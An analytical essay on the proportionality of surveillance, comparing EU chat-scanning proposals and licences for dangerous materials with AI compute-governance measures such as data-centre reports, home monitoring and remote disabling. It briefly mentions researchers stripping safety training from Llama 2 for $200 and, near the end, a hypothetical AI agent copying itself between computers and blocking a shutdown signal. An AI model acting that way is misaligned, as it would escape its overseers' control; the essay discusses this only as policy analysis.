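In May 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed letting national authorities order a messaging service to search its users' messages for child sexual abuse material and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Authorities could issue an order if they had evidence of a significant risk that people were using the service for such abuse. An order would cover every user and could last up to two years, or one year for grooming.

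Services with end-to-end encryption could comply by abandoning it, building a backdoor, or checking each message on the user's device before encrypting it. This last method, client-side scanning, is the closest thing in current European politics to a program that monitors a personal computer from inside.

The most influential objection came from the Council Legal Service (2023), which advises the EU's member governments. In a confidential opinion that later leaked, it accepted that the aim was beyond dispute but saw a serious risk that the Court of Justice would strike the orders down. Even an order naming only one service would be general, because the evidence would link the service to crime without implicating most of its users. Offenders would also move to other services, and the authorities would then have to extend the orders, which could lead to permanent surveillance of all private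 communications.

The lawyers' opinion relied on *La Quadrature du Net*. They reasoned that if only a threat to national security can justify screening everyone's traffic data, then fighting child abuse is unlikely to justify screening the content of messages, because child abuse is a terrible crime but not a threat of that kind. They also warned that general access to this content might compromise the essence of the right to privacy. *Fundamental rights assessment of the framework for detection orders*, an academic study, likewise concludes from the case law that indiscriminate analysis of confidential messages affects the essence of the right.

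The Council Legal Service also objected that the proposal was unclear. It required "sufficiently reliable" technology without stating an acceptable error rate and left companies to choose the method, so nobody could tell from the law how intrusive it would be. The lawyers recommended limiting orders to people whom the authorities reasonably believe to be at least indirectly connected with abuse.

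This was a prediction, because the Court of Justice had never ruled on compulsory scanning of messages. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission cannot conclude “with absolute certainty” that detection orders are compatible*, the Commission defended its proposal in a note to member states but could not conclude "with absolute certainty" that the orders were compatible with the Charter.

By late 2026 the argument had moved on to voluntary scanning, in which companies search messages without an order. EU privacy law normally forbids this, so companies need a temporary exemption. In March 2026 the European Parliament refused, by 311 votes to 228, to extend the existing exemption (European Parliament summary, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026), and it expired on 3 April. In July the EU adopted a new exemption that lasts until April 2028 and excludes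 end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

The member governments want to make voluntary scanning permanent. At least nine of them would let companies search for known images, new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. Parliament wants searches to be approved in advance and limited to specific users and known images. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) reported that Ireland, the governments' chief negotiator, had no mandate to accept such targeted orders for private messages.

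Supporters of broad scanning point to the amount of abuse material online. Spain's representative told the other governments that civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection group, says technology for matching known images works and preserves privacy. But nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* by the campaigner Patrick Breyer (2026).

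Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave end-to-end encrypted messages out of the law. On 1 December, a leaked Irish proposal removed the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). The association's president added that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become lawful because companies do it voluntarily. This is a fair point, since users have not agreed to the scanning, although they can switch to another app.

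As of early December, the final round of talks was due on the 8th, and it was uncertain whether the two sides would agree. If they do not, the temporary exemption continues until 2028.

### Licences for dangerous materials

Governments impose much stricter controls on some hazards, and hardly anyone objects. In the United States, a company needs a federal licence to hold more than tiny amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In countries without nuclear weapons, international inspectors check that none of this material has gone missing. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as possibly enough to build a bomb.

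American laboratories must register before they work with pathogens such as the Ebola virus or the bacterium that causes anthrax. Government inspectors visit them, and the FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access. Only a few hundred organisations have registered.

Explosives have many more lawful users, including miners, demolition firms and film crews. In the United States, people generally need a federal licence or permit to buy them, which involves a background check and storage inspections. But a hobbyist can buy up to 50 pounds of black powder for antique guns without a licence or permit.

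The EU has a similar approach to chemicals that people can turn into explosives. Anyone can buy hydrogen peroxide at the 3% strength that pharmacies sell for cleaning cuts. Members of the public can buy it above 12% only if their country runs a licensing scheme, and they cannot buy it above 35% at all. Businesses that need it can still get it, and sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

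These controls are easy to accept for several reasons. Few people want plutonium or Ebola, so the rules burden a small group, most of whom work for organisations that can handle the paperwork. Almost nobody has a lawful use for such materials at home. Where a material does have common uses, as peroxide does, a limit on strength or quantity still permits most of them. An inspector who counts sticks of dynamite also learns almost nothing about the owner's opinions, health or friendships.

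It also helps if officials can detect the material. American ports pass nearly all incoming shipping containers through radiation detectors. The detectors sometimes react to cat litter or ceramic tiles, which contain traces of natural radioactivity, but they reveal nothing about a shipment beyond its radioactivity. They are far from perfect, because a smuggler can shield enriched uranium quite easily. A vial of bacteria gives off no signal, so biological controls depend much more on registering laboratories and vetting their staff.

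Licensing does not prevent misuse by people who already have permission. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory, though some experts doubt this. Congress responded by tightening the checks on laboratories and their staff, and did not order searches of the homes of people who had never handled anthrax.

Having few licence holders is not essential. More than 230 million Americans have a driving licence, and most of them accept the test, the photograph and the number plate because these reveal little about their private lives. A light burden can fall on nearly everyone, and a heavy one can fall on a few people whom the authorities have reason to single out:

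| | People with a connection to the danger | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Slight intrusion | Inspecting a store of explosives | Scanning cargo for radiation; recording who uses an internet address |
| Serious intrusion | Tapping a suspect's phone with a judge's approval | Storing everyone's location records; scanning everyone's messages |

Courts are reluctant to allow serious intrusions that affect everyone. The Court of Justice of the European Union allows them only during a real threat to national security and for a limited time. The European Court of Human Rights allows bulk interception if an independent body authorises and supervises it. But these safeguards may not make a measure proportionate if it would also make everyone's devices less secure, because a judge who approves a search of one phone cannot stop criminals from exploiting the weakness in all the others.

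The size of the danger matters less in this pattern than one might expect. A nuclear bomb could kill far more people than any of the crimes in these cases, yet governments do not search every home for plutonium. They can guard the few places that produce and store it, which is less intrusive and more likely to work.

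## Applying the proportionality test to personal computing

Suppose a legislature wants to stop people from using AI to commit mass murder. It is considering five measures:

- reports from companies with large data centres about their biggest training runs and safety tests
- identity checks on customers who rent very large amounts of compute from cloud companies
- licences, with a background check, for anyone who buys a powerful graphics card
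- monitoring software on every home computer with such a card, which alerts the authorities to dangerous use
- a mechanism that lets the authorities disable any of those computers remotely

All five measures share an aim that is important enough to justify limiting some rights. Under EU case law, a government that wanted to screen everyone would also need evidence that the threat was real and at least foreseeable. The measures differ much more on the other three questions.

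| Measure | Would it help? | Is it necessary? | Is the balance fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre reports | Yes, as a warning | Probably | Yes |
| Cloud identity checks | Yes, against large jobs | Probably, above a high threshold | Yes |
| Licences for cards | A little | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Home monitoring | Somewhat, with many false alarms | Not while better options remain | No |
| Remote disabling at home | Only against a known target | No | No |

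### Which measures would help

Without revealing what anyone does at home, reports from data centres would give officials early warning of abilities that home computers might have six months to two years later. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls this a "preview" of what many more people, including malicious ones, will soon be able to use.

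Identity checks could expose someone who rents thousands of chips to train a dangerous model. A careful criminal might use a front company or split the job among several cloud providers, but both cost money and leave records.

Licences for graphics cards would help much less. A background check can stop a buyer with a criminal record, but many would-be attackers have none. Licences would not cover cards that people already own and could sell to one another. An official who approves a purchase also learns nothing about what the buyer will do with the card.

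Remote disabling works only if someone knows which computer to disable, so it depends on another source of information, such as a police investigation or monitoring software.

### A hundred attackers among 100 million owners

Monitoring software, like a filter for 3D-printed gun parts, can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose 100 million people own powerful home computers and 100 of them are planning mass murder. If the software flags 99% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 other people.

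| | Owners | Owners flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 99 |
| Innocent people | 99,999,900 | about 100,000 |

Only 99 of roughly 100,100 flags are right, or about one in a thousand. The software flags 99% of attackers and 0.1% of innocent people, so a flag multiplies the odds that an owner is an attacker by 990, but those odds start at about one in a million. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

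The result is worse if the software keeps checking. If it tested every computer once a week and its mistakes were random, about 5% of innocent owners, or 5 million people, would set off at least one false alarm in a year.

A supporter could reply that the flags are still useful, since they narrow the search from 100 million people to 100,000 and miss only one attacker. If investigators spent ten hours on each flag, they would need about a million hours, or some 550 officers working for a year. A government that expected mass murder could assign that many. The greater harm would be to the 100,000 innocent people whose private questions a stranger would read.

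The software would also probably keep flagging the same kinds of people, such as microbiologists, security researchers and crime novelists, because they ask questions that an attacker might ask. A second program used to check the flags would tend to make the same mistakes, so it would remove fewer false alarms than expected from its accuracy.

The example's least realistic assumption is that the software catches 99% of attackers. Attackers have the most reason to disable it, and it would run on computers they control. If half of them disabled it, it would catch about 50 attackers, and the number of innocent people flagged would not change.

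Monitoring a smaller group would produce a smaller share of false alarms. Suppose police have other evidence against 10,000 people, of whom 50 are attackers. The same software would flag about 50 attackers and 10 innocent people, so five flags in six would be correct. It would miss the 50 attackers whom nobody suspected, but police could get a judge's approval for each search, and 99.99% of owners would keep their privacy.

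Britain has chosen a narrow search of this kind at its borders. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), officers may order a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains child sexual abuse material. Software then takes about 15 seconds to compare the files with a police database of known images. It does not copy the files or search for anything else. In trials with volunteers, 70% of the 44 devices examined produced useful intelligence, although only a third of that intelligence concerned child protection. The sample was small, and about a fifth of the travellers asked had refused.

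A court would probably accept that monitoring every home computer helps to some extent, since European judges rarely reject a measure just because some criminals can evade it. How the law responded to a flag would matter more. A flag that is right once in a thousand times is poor evidence of guilt, as possessing a little hashish oil was poor evidence of drug dealing in *Oakes*. Automatically disabling every flagged computer would deprive about 100,000 innocent people of their machines to stop 99 attackers.

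### Five guardrails for compute governance

To show that home monitoring is necessary, the government would argue that nothing else can catch someone who works alone and offline. That may be true of any single alternative, but the fair comparison is between all the alternatives together, with and without home monitoring.

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for compute governance:

- Leave small-scale computing, and chips that are not meant for AI, out of the rules.
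- Use methods and technologies that protect privacy.
- Control compute only where governments need to prevent a harm in advance, for example because nobody could pay for the damage afterwards.
- Review the thresholds and the lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
- Add legal safeguards, such as limits on what regulators may ask for, protection for whistleblowers and review by a court.

The rule about small-scale computing would exclude all three measures aimed at home computers. It would do so with little loss of precision, because in 2022 data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Sastry and colleagues also point out that the identity checks in President Biden's 2023 order covered only customers renting enough compute to train a model with 10^26 operations. That much compute would have cost at least $100 million at the time,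 far more than any individual or university laboratory could afford. The cloud company could identify such customers from records it already keeps.

Annual reviews matter because a regulator that keeps lowering a threshold may end up covering people whom the rule was never meant to affect.

These guardrails make controls on data centres easier to defend, but they do not remove the danger from the hardware they exclude. Sastry and colleagues warn that gaming cards and AI chips may become harder to distinguish. They propose using the large, regulated computers to develop defences before dangerous abilities spread to the small ones. The plan is sensible, but it depends on someone building the defences in time.

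### A report that reveals only one fact

An attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity, its state or what it is running. Attestations could let a data centre prove that it kept to a limit without revealing its customers' work.

Suppose a group of chips may perform at most 10^24 operations a month, and a protected counter adds up the operations. At the end of the month, the regulator sends the chips a random number. The chips check whether the total is within the limit and sign a reply containing the random number and either "yes" or "no". The regulator checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from the right chips, and the random number to confirm that nobody has reused last month's reply.

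The regulator learns a single bit of information. Sastry and colleagues compare such methods to the "information barriers" developed for nuclear inspections, which can confirm that a warhead complies with an agreement without revealing its secrets.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are not ready to be trusted with much. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, say the chips would need to resist tampering by skilled attackers, perhaps including governments. They also warn that a careless design could give governments a new way to watch their citizens.

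A regulator could distinguish more than a million possibilities by asking a chip 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. The law would therefore have to fix the question in advance, and outside experts would have to be able to check that the chip answers no other question.

Attestation is much less helpful at home. A data centre can usefully report that it stayed below a limit, but a home computer could stay below any practical limit and still give someone instructions for a weapon. To report that it had given no dangerous answers, the computer would have to inspect every answer. Even if the owner revealed only one bit, it would be the same unreliable flag as in the example of 100 million owners.

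Manufacturers may also have their own reasons to put such mechanisms in gaming cards. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have linked large numbers of gaming cards to train AI, which breaks Nvidia's terms of service. They suggest that a chip company might want to monitor its products so it can sell gaming cards and the more expensive data-centre chips to different customers. Once the cards contained the mechanism, a legislature could extend it to home users more cheaply.

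### Acting before a model reaches the home

A government can also test a model before its developer publishes the weights and delay publication if the model is too dangerous. Testing before publication is important because safeguards in a published model are easy to remove. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat for $200 with one graphics processor.

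Controls on release affect a few developers and require no software in anyone's home, but researchers and small companies lose access to a useful model. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of the most advanced open-weight models probably outweighed their additional risks, but added that this could change. He treats whether to publish the most advanced models as a separate question from whether open models are desirable in general. A government could therefore restrict one model with a proven dangerous ability and leave the thousands of others alone.

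The main weakness of these controls is that they apply only within one country. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so an American rule would give limited protection unless China adopted a similar one.

Screening DNA orders works at a later stage. Many companies that make DNA already voluntarily compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This catches an attacker who needs to buy the DNA, regardless of which AI model they used or where it ran. It also monitors only a small group. Most customers are laboratories, which makes a background check more informative, and the company sees an order for DNA rather than someone's private conversations.

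DNA screening has gaps. Some companies do not screen, and a customer could split a dangerous sequence between several orders. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign the genes for toxins so that screening software missed many of them. A software update caught most, but not all, of the redesigned genes. DNA screening also does not prevent cyberattacks. Still, a government that left these gaps open would struggle to persuade a court that it needed to monitor 100 million home computers.

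Remote disabling also has simpler substitutes. If police know which computer an attacker is using, they can get a warrant and seize it. If the computer is attacking others over the internet, the internet provider can disconnect it within minutes. Remote disabling would be faster than a search when the computer is offline, but the attacker could still have a copy of the model on another computer.

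### Britain's ban on models made for child abuse images

Criminal law can apply to a model on a home computer without requiring anyone to monitor the computer. Britain already bans child sexual abuse images, including those made with AI. A new offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also bans making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "thing", including a program or an electronic file, that someone made or adapted for creating such images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

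Parliament has passed the offence, but in late August 2026 it was not yet in force anywhere in the United Kingdom, according to the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It takes effect on a date set by a minister.

The government's factsheet describes offenders who train ordinary image models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. It says the law will not criminalise AI developers. The law's wording broadly supports this because it covers only models "made or adapted" for the banned use, not general image generators that someone could misuse.

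The Act also protects people who receive such a model without asking for it and do not keep it for an unreasonable time, and people who neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. The accused must prove these defences, which could be difficult for someone who has downloaded hundreds of models. Further defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and the internet regulator, and ministers can authorise other organisations to test models.

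This offence is much less intrusive than monitoring everyone, because police need a reason to investigate a particular person, and computer owners who have no such model don't have to install or report anything. Parliament also had evidence of actual harm. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos, up from about 13 the year before.

A legislature could try to write a similar offence for models adapted to help with biological weapons. This offence would be harder to define because a model trained on dangerous viruses might also help someone design a vaccine, whereas an image model trained on child abuse has almost no lawful use. The law might have to require proof that the owner intended harm, which would protect researchers but make convictions more difficult.

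Bostrom would add that the threat of five years in prison does not deter someone who is willing to die. But a possession offence also lets police arrest a person who has obtained the model and has not yet used it. They still have to find that person, usually through a tip, a purchase or a message to an accomplice. The case for home monitoring is strongest for someone who confides in nobody and buys nothing unusual, because police might otherwise miss them.

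### Weighing a small chance of an enormous harm

The last question is whether the benefits outweigh the intrusion. The intrusion is certain and affects everyone who owns a powerful graphics card, while the benefit is a lower probability of a disaster that has never happened.

One way to compare the benefit of monitoring with its intrusion is expected value, which multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability. Suppose monitoring 100 million computers would cut the annual chance of an attack that kills a billion people by one in a million, saving an average of 1,000 lives a year. At $10 million a life, a round figure somewhat below what US agencies use, that is worth $10 billion a year. If the average owner would pay $100 a year to avoid being monitored, the intrusion also costs $10 billion a year.

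The argument deserves some weight, because people tend to neglect disasters they have not seen. But the programme in this example only breaks even. It would be worth ten times its cost if it cut the risk by one in 100,000, but only a tenth of its cost if it cut the risk by one in ten million. Nobody can currently estimate the reduction in risk to within a factor of ten. The $100 figure is also doubtful, because it leaves out people who stop asking lawful questions because they think someone might read them.

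The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the broad precautionary principle, under which a government should restrict anything that might cause serious harm. Restrictions carry risks too, so the principle would often forbid both acting and doing nothing. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he defends a narrower principle for catastrophes. Governments should consider them even when they are unlikely, and may spend more than the expected loss to prevent them, as a homeowner does when buying fire insurance. When nobody can assign probabilities, it may sometimes be reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Sunstein still wants governments to weigh the costs of a precaution and any new dangers it creates.

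The principle of choosing the option with the least terrible worst case gives good support to data-centre reports and DNA screening, which are inexpensive precautions. It gives much less support to home monitoring, and does not settle whether to adopt it, because disaster is possible with or without it. A future government could use the monitoring software to find its opponents, or an attacker could take over 100 million computers through one flaw.

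Sunstein also warned, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), that a frightened majority may accept restrictions too readily when a minority bears the burden. Home monitoring would formally apply to everyone with a powerful card, which might provoke enough opposition to stop a careless law. But most owners would never notice a false alarm, while chemists, security researchers and people who prefer uncensored models would be investigated repeatedly.

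### Whether a large enough danger would justify anything

If governments multiply harm by probability, someone who imagines a large enough harm can seemingly justify any measure. Bostrom himself illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him an enormous reward the next day. Pascal does not believe him, but however small he thinks the chance is, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

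An official could argue the same way. If a billion deaths multiplied by a tiny probability did not justify monitoring, the official could cite human extinction instead and count among the losses all the people who might otherwise live in the future.

Ignoring every small probability would be a mistake. The US nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of about one in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core, and few people think it should act only on more likely accidents. Engineers can estimate the probability of such damage from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. An official who simply asserts a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has no comparable evidence for choosing that figure over one in a trillion.

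If the official may count speculative dangers, so may opponents, who could assign a one-in-a-million chance to a permanent tyranny built on the monitoring system. Neither side's estimate would have evidence behind it, so the test would favor whoever imagined the larger disaster.

The calculation should also use only the risk that the measure removes, which may be much smaller than the whole danger. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack using a home AI model over the next ten years is one in 1,000. If release controls, DNA screening and ordinary police work prevented 80% of such attacks, the chance would fall to one in 5,000. Home monitoring that stopped half of the rest would then remove one chance in 10,000, compared with one in 2,000 if the other measures didn't exist. The same intrusion is therefore harder to justify when the alternatives work well.

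### Evidence that would change the result

The case for monitoring home computing would be strengthened most by a demonstration that a model running on a home graphics card lets untrained people complete an attack. Showing that the model can answer examination questions would not be enough. Researchers could ask two groups of novices to carry out the relevant laboratory work with a harmless organism, giving one group the model and the other only a search engine. If the group with the model succeeded far more often, a court would have evidence of a foreseeable threat.

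O'Gara and colleagues judged in 2025 that models had a limited but growing ability to help malicious people cause large-scale harm. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2025 assessment is weak reassurance about the models of late 2026.

The government would also have to show that the alternatives had failed or come too late. For instance, the dangerous weights might already be on thousands of computers, and attackers might be able to make what they needed without ordering DNA or specialised equipment. It would then need evidence from independent testers, who would have to try to evade the software, measure how often it falsely flagged real chemists and novelists, and look for flaws that an attacker could exploit. A false-alarm rate of one in a million, with most attackers still unable to evade the software, would substantially strengthen the government's case, but nothing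 close to that exists.

Even with all this evidence, a court would probably expect the government to start with people it had some reason to suspect and to set an end date for the programme.

Licences would need less evidence to justify them because they reveal less. If attackers needed 50 gaming cards to train a dangerous model, requiring a licence to buy 50 at once would affect very few ordinary owners and could well be proportionate. Requiring a licence for one card would remain hard to justify unless background checks proved good at identifying attackers.

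Data-centre reports and identity checks could become disproportionate if governments expanded them. A duty to report the total compute used in a training run is easy to defend, but it would be harder to defend a duty to hand over customers' prompts or an identity check on a student who rents one chip for an afternoon.

Remotely disabling home computers would require the most unusual evidence to justify. The strongest case would be an AI agent copying itself between home computers faster than owners could remove it or internet providers could disconnect those computers. Even then, the government would have to show that the agent could not block the shutdown signal or send one itself.
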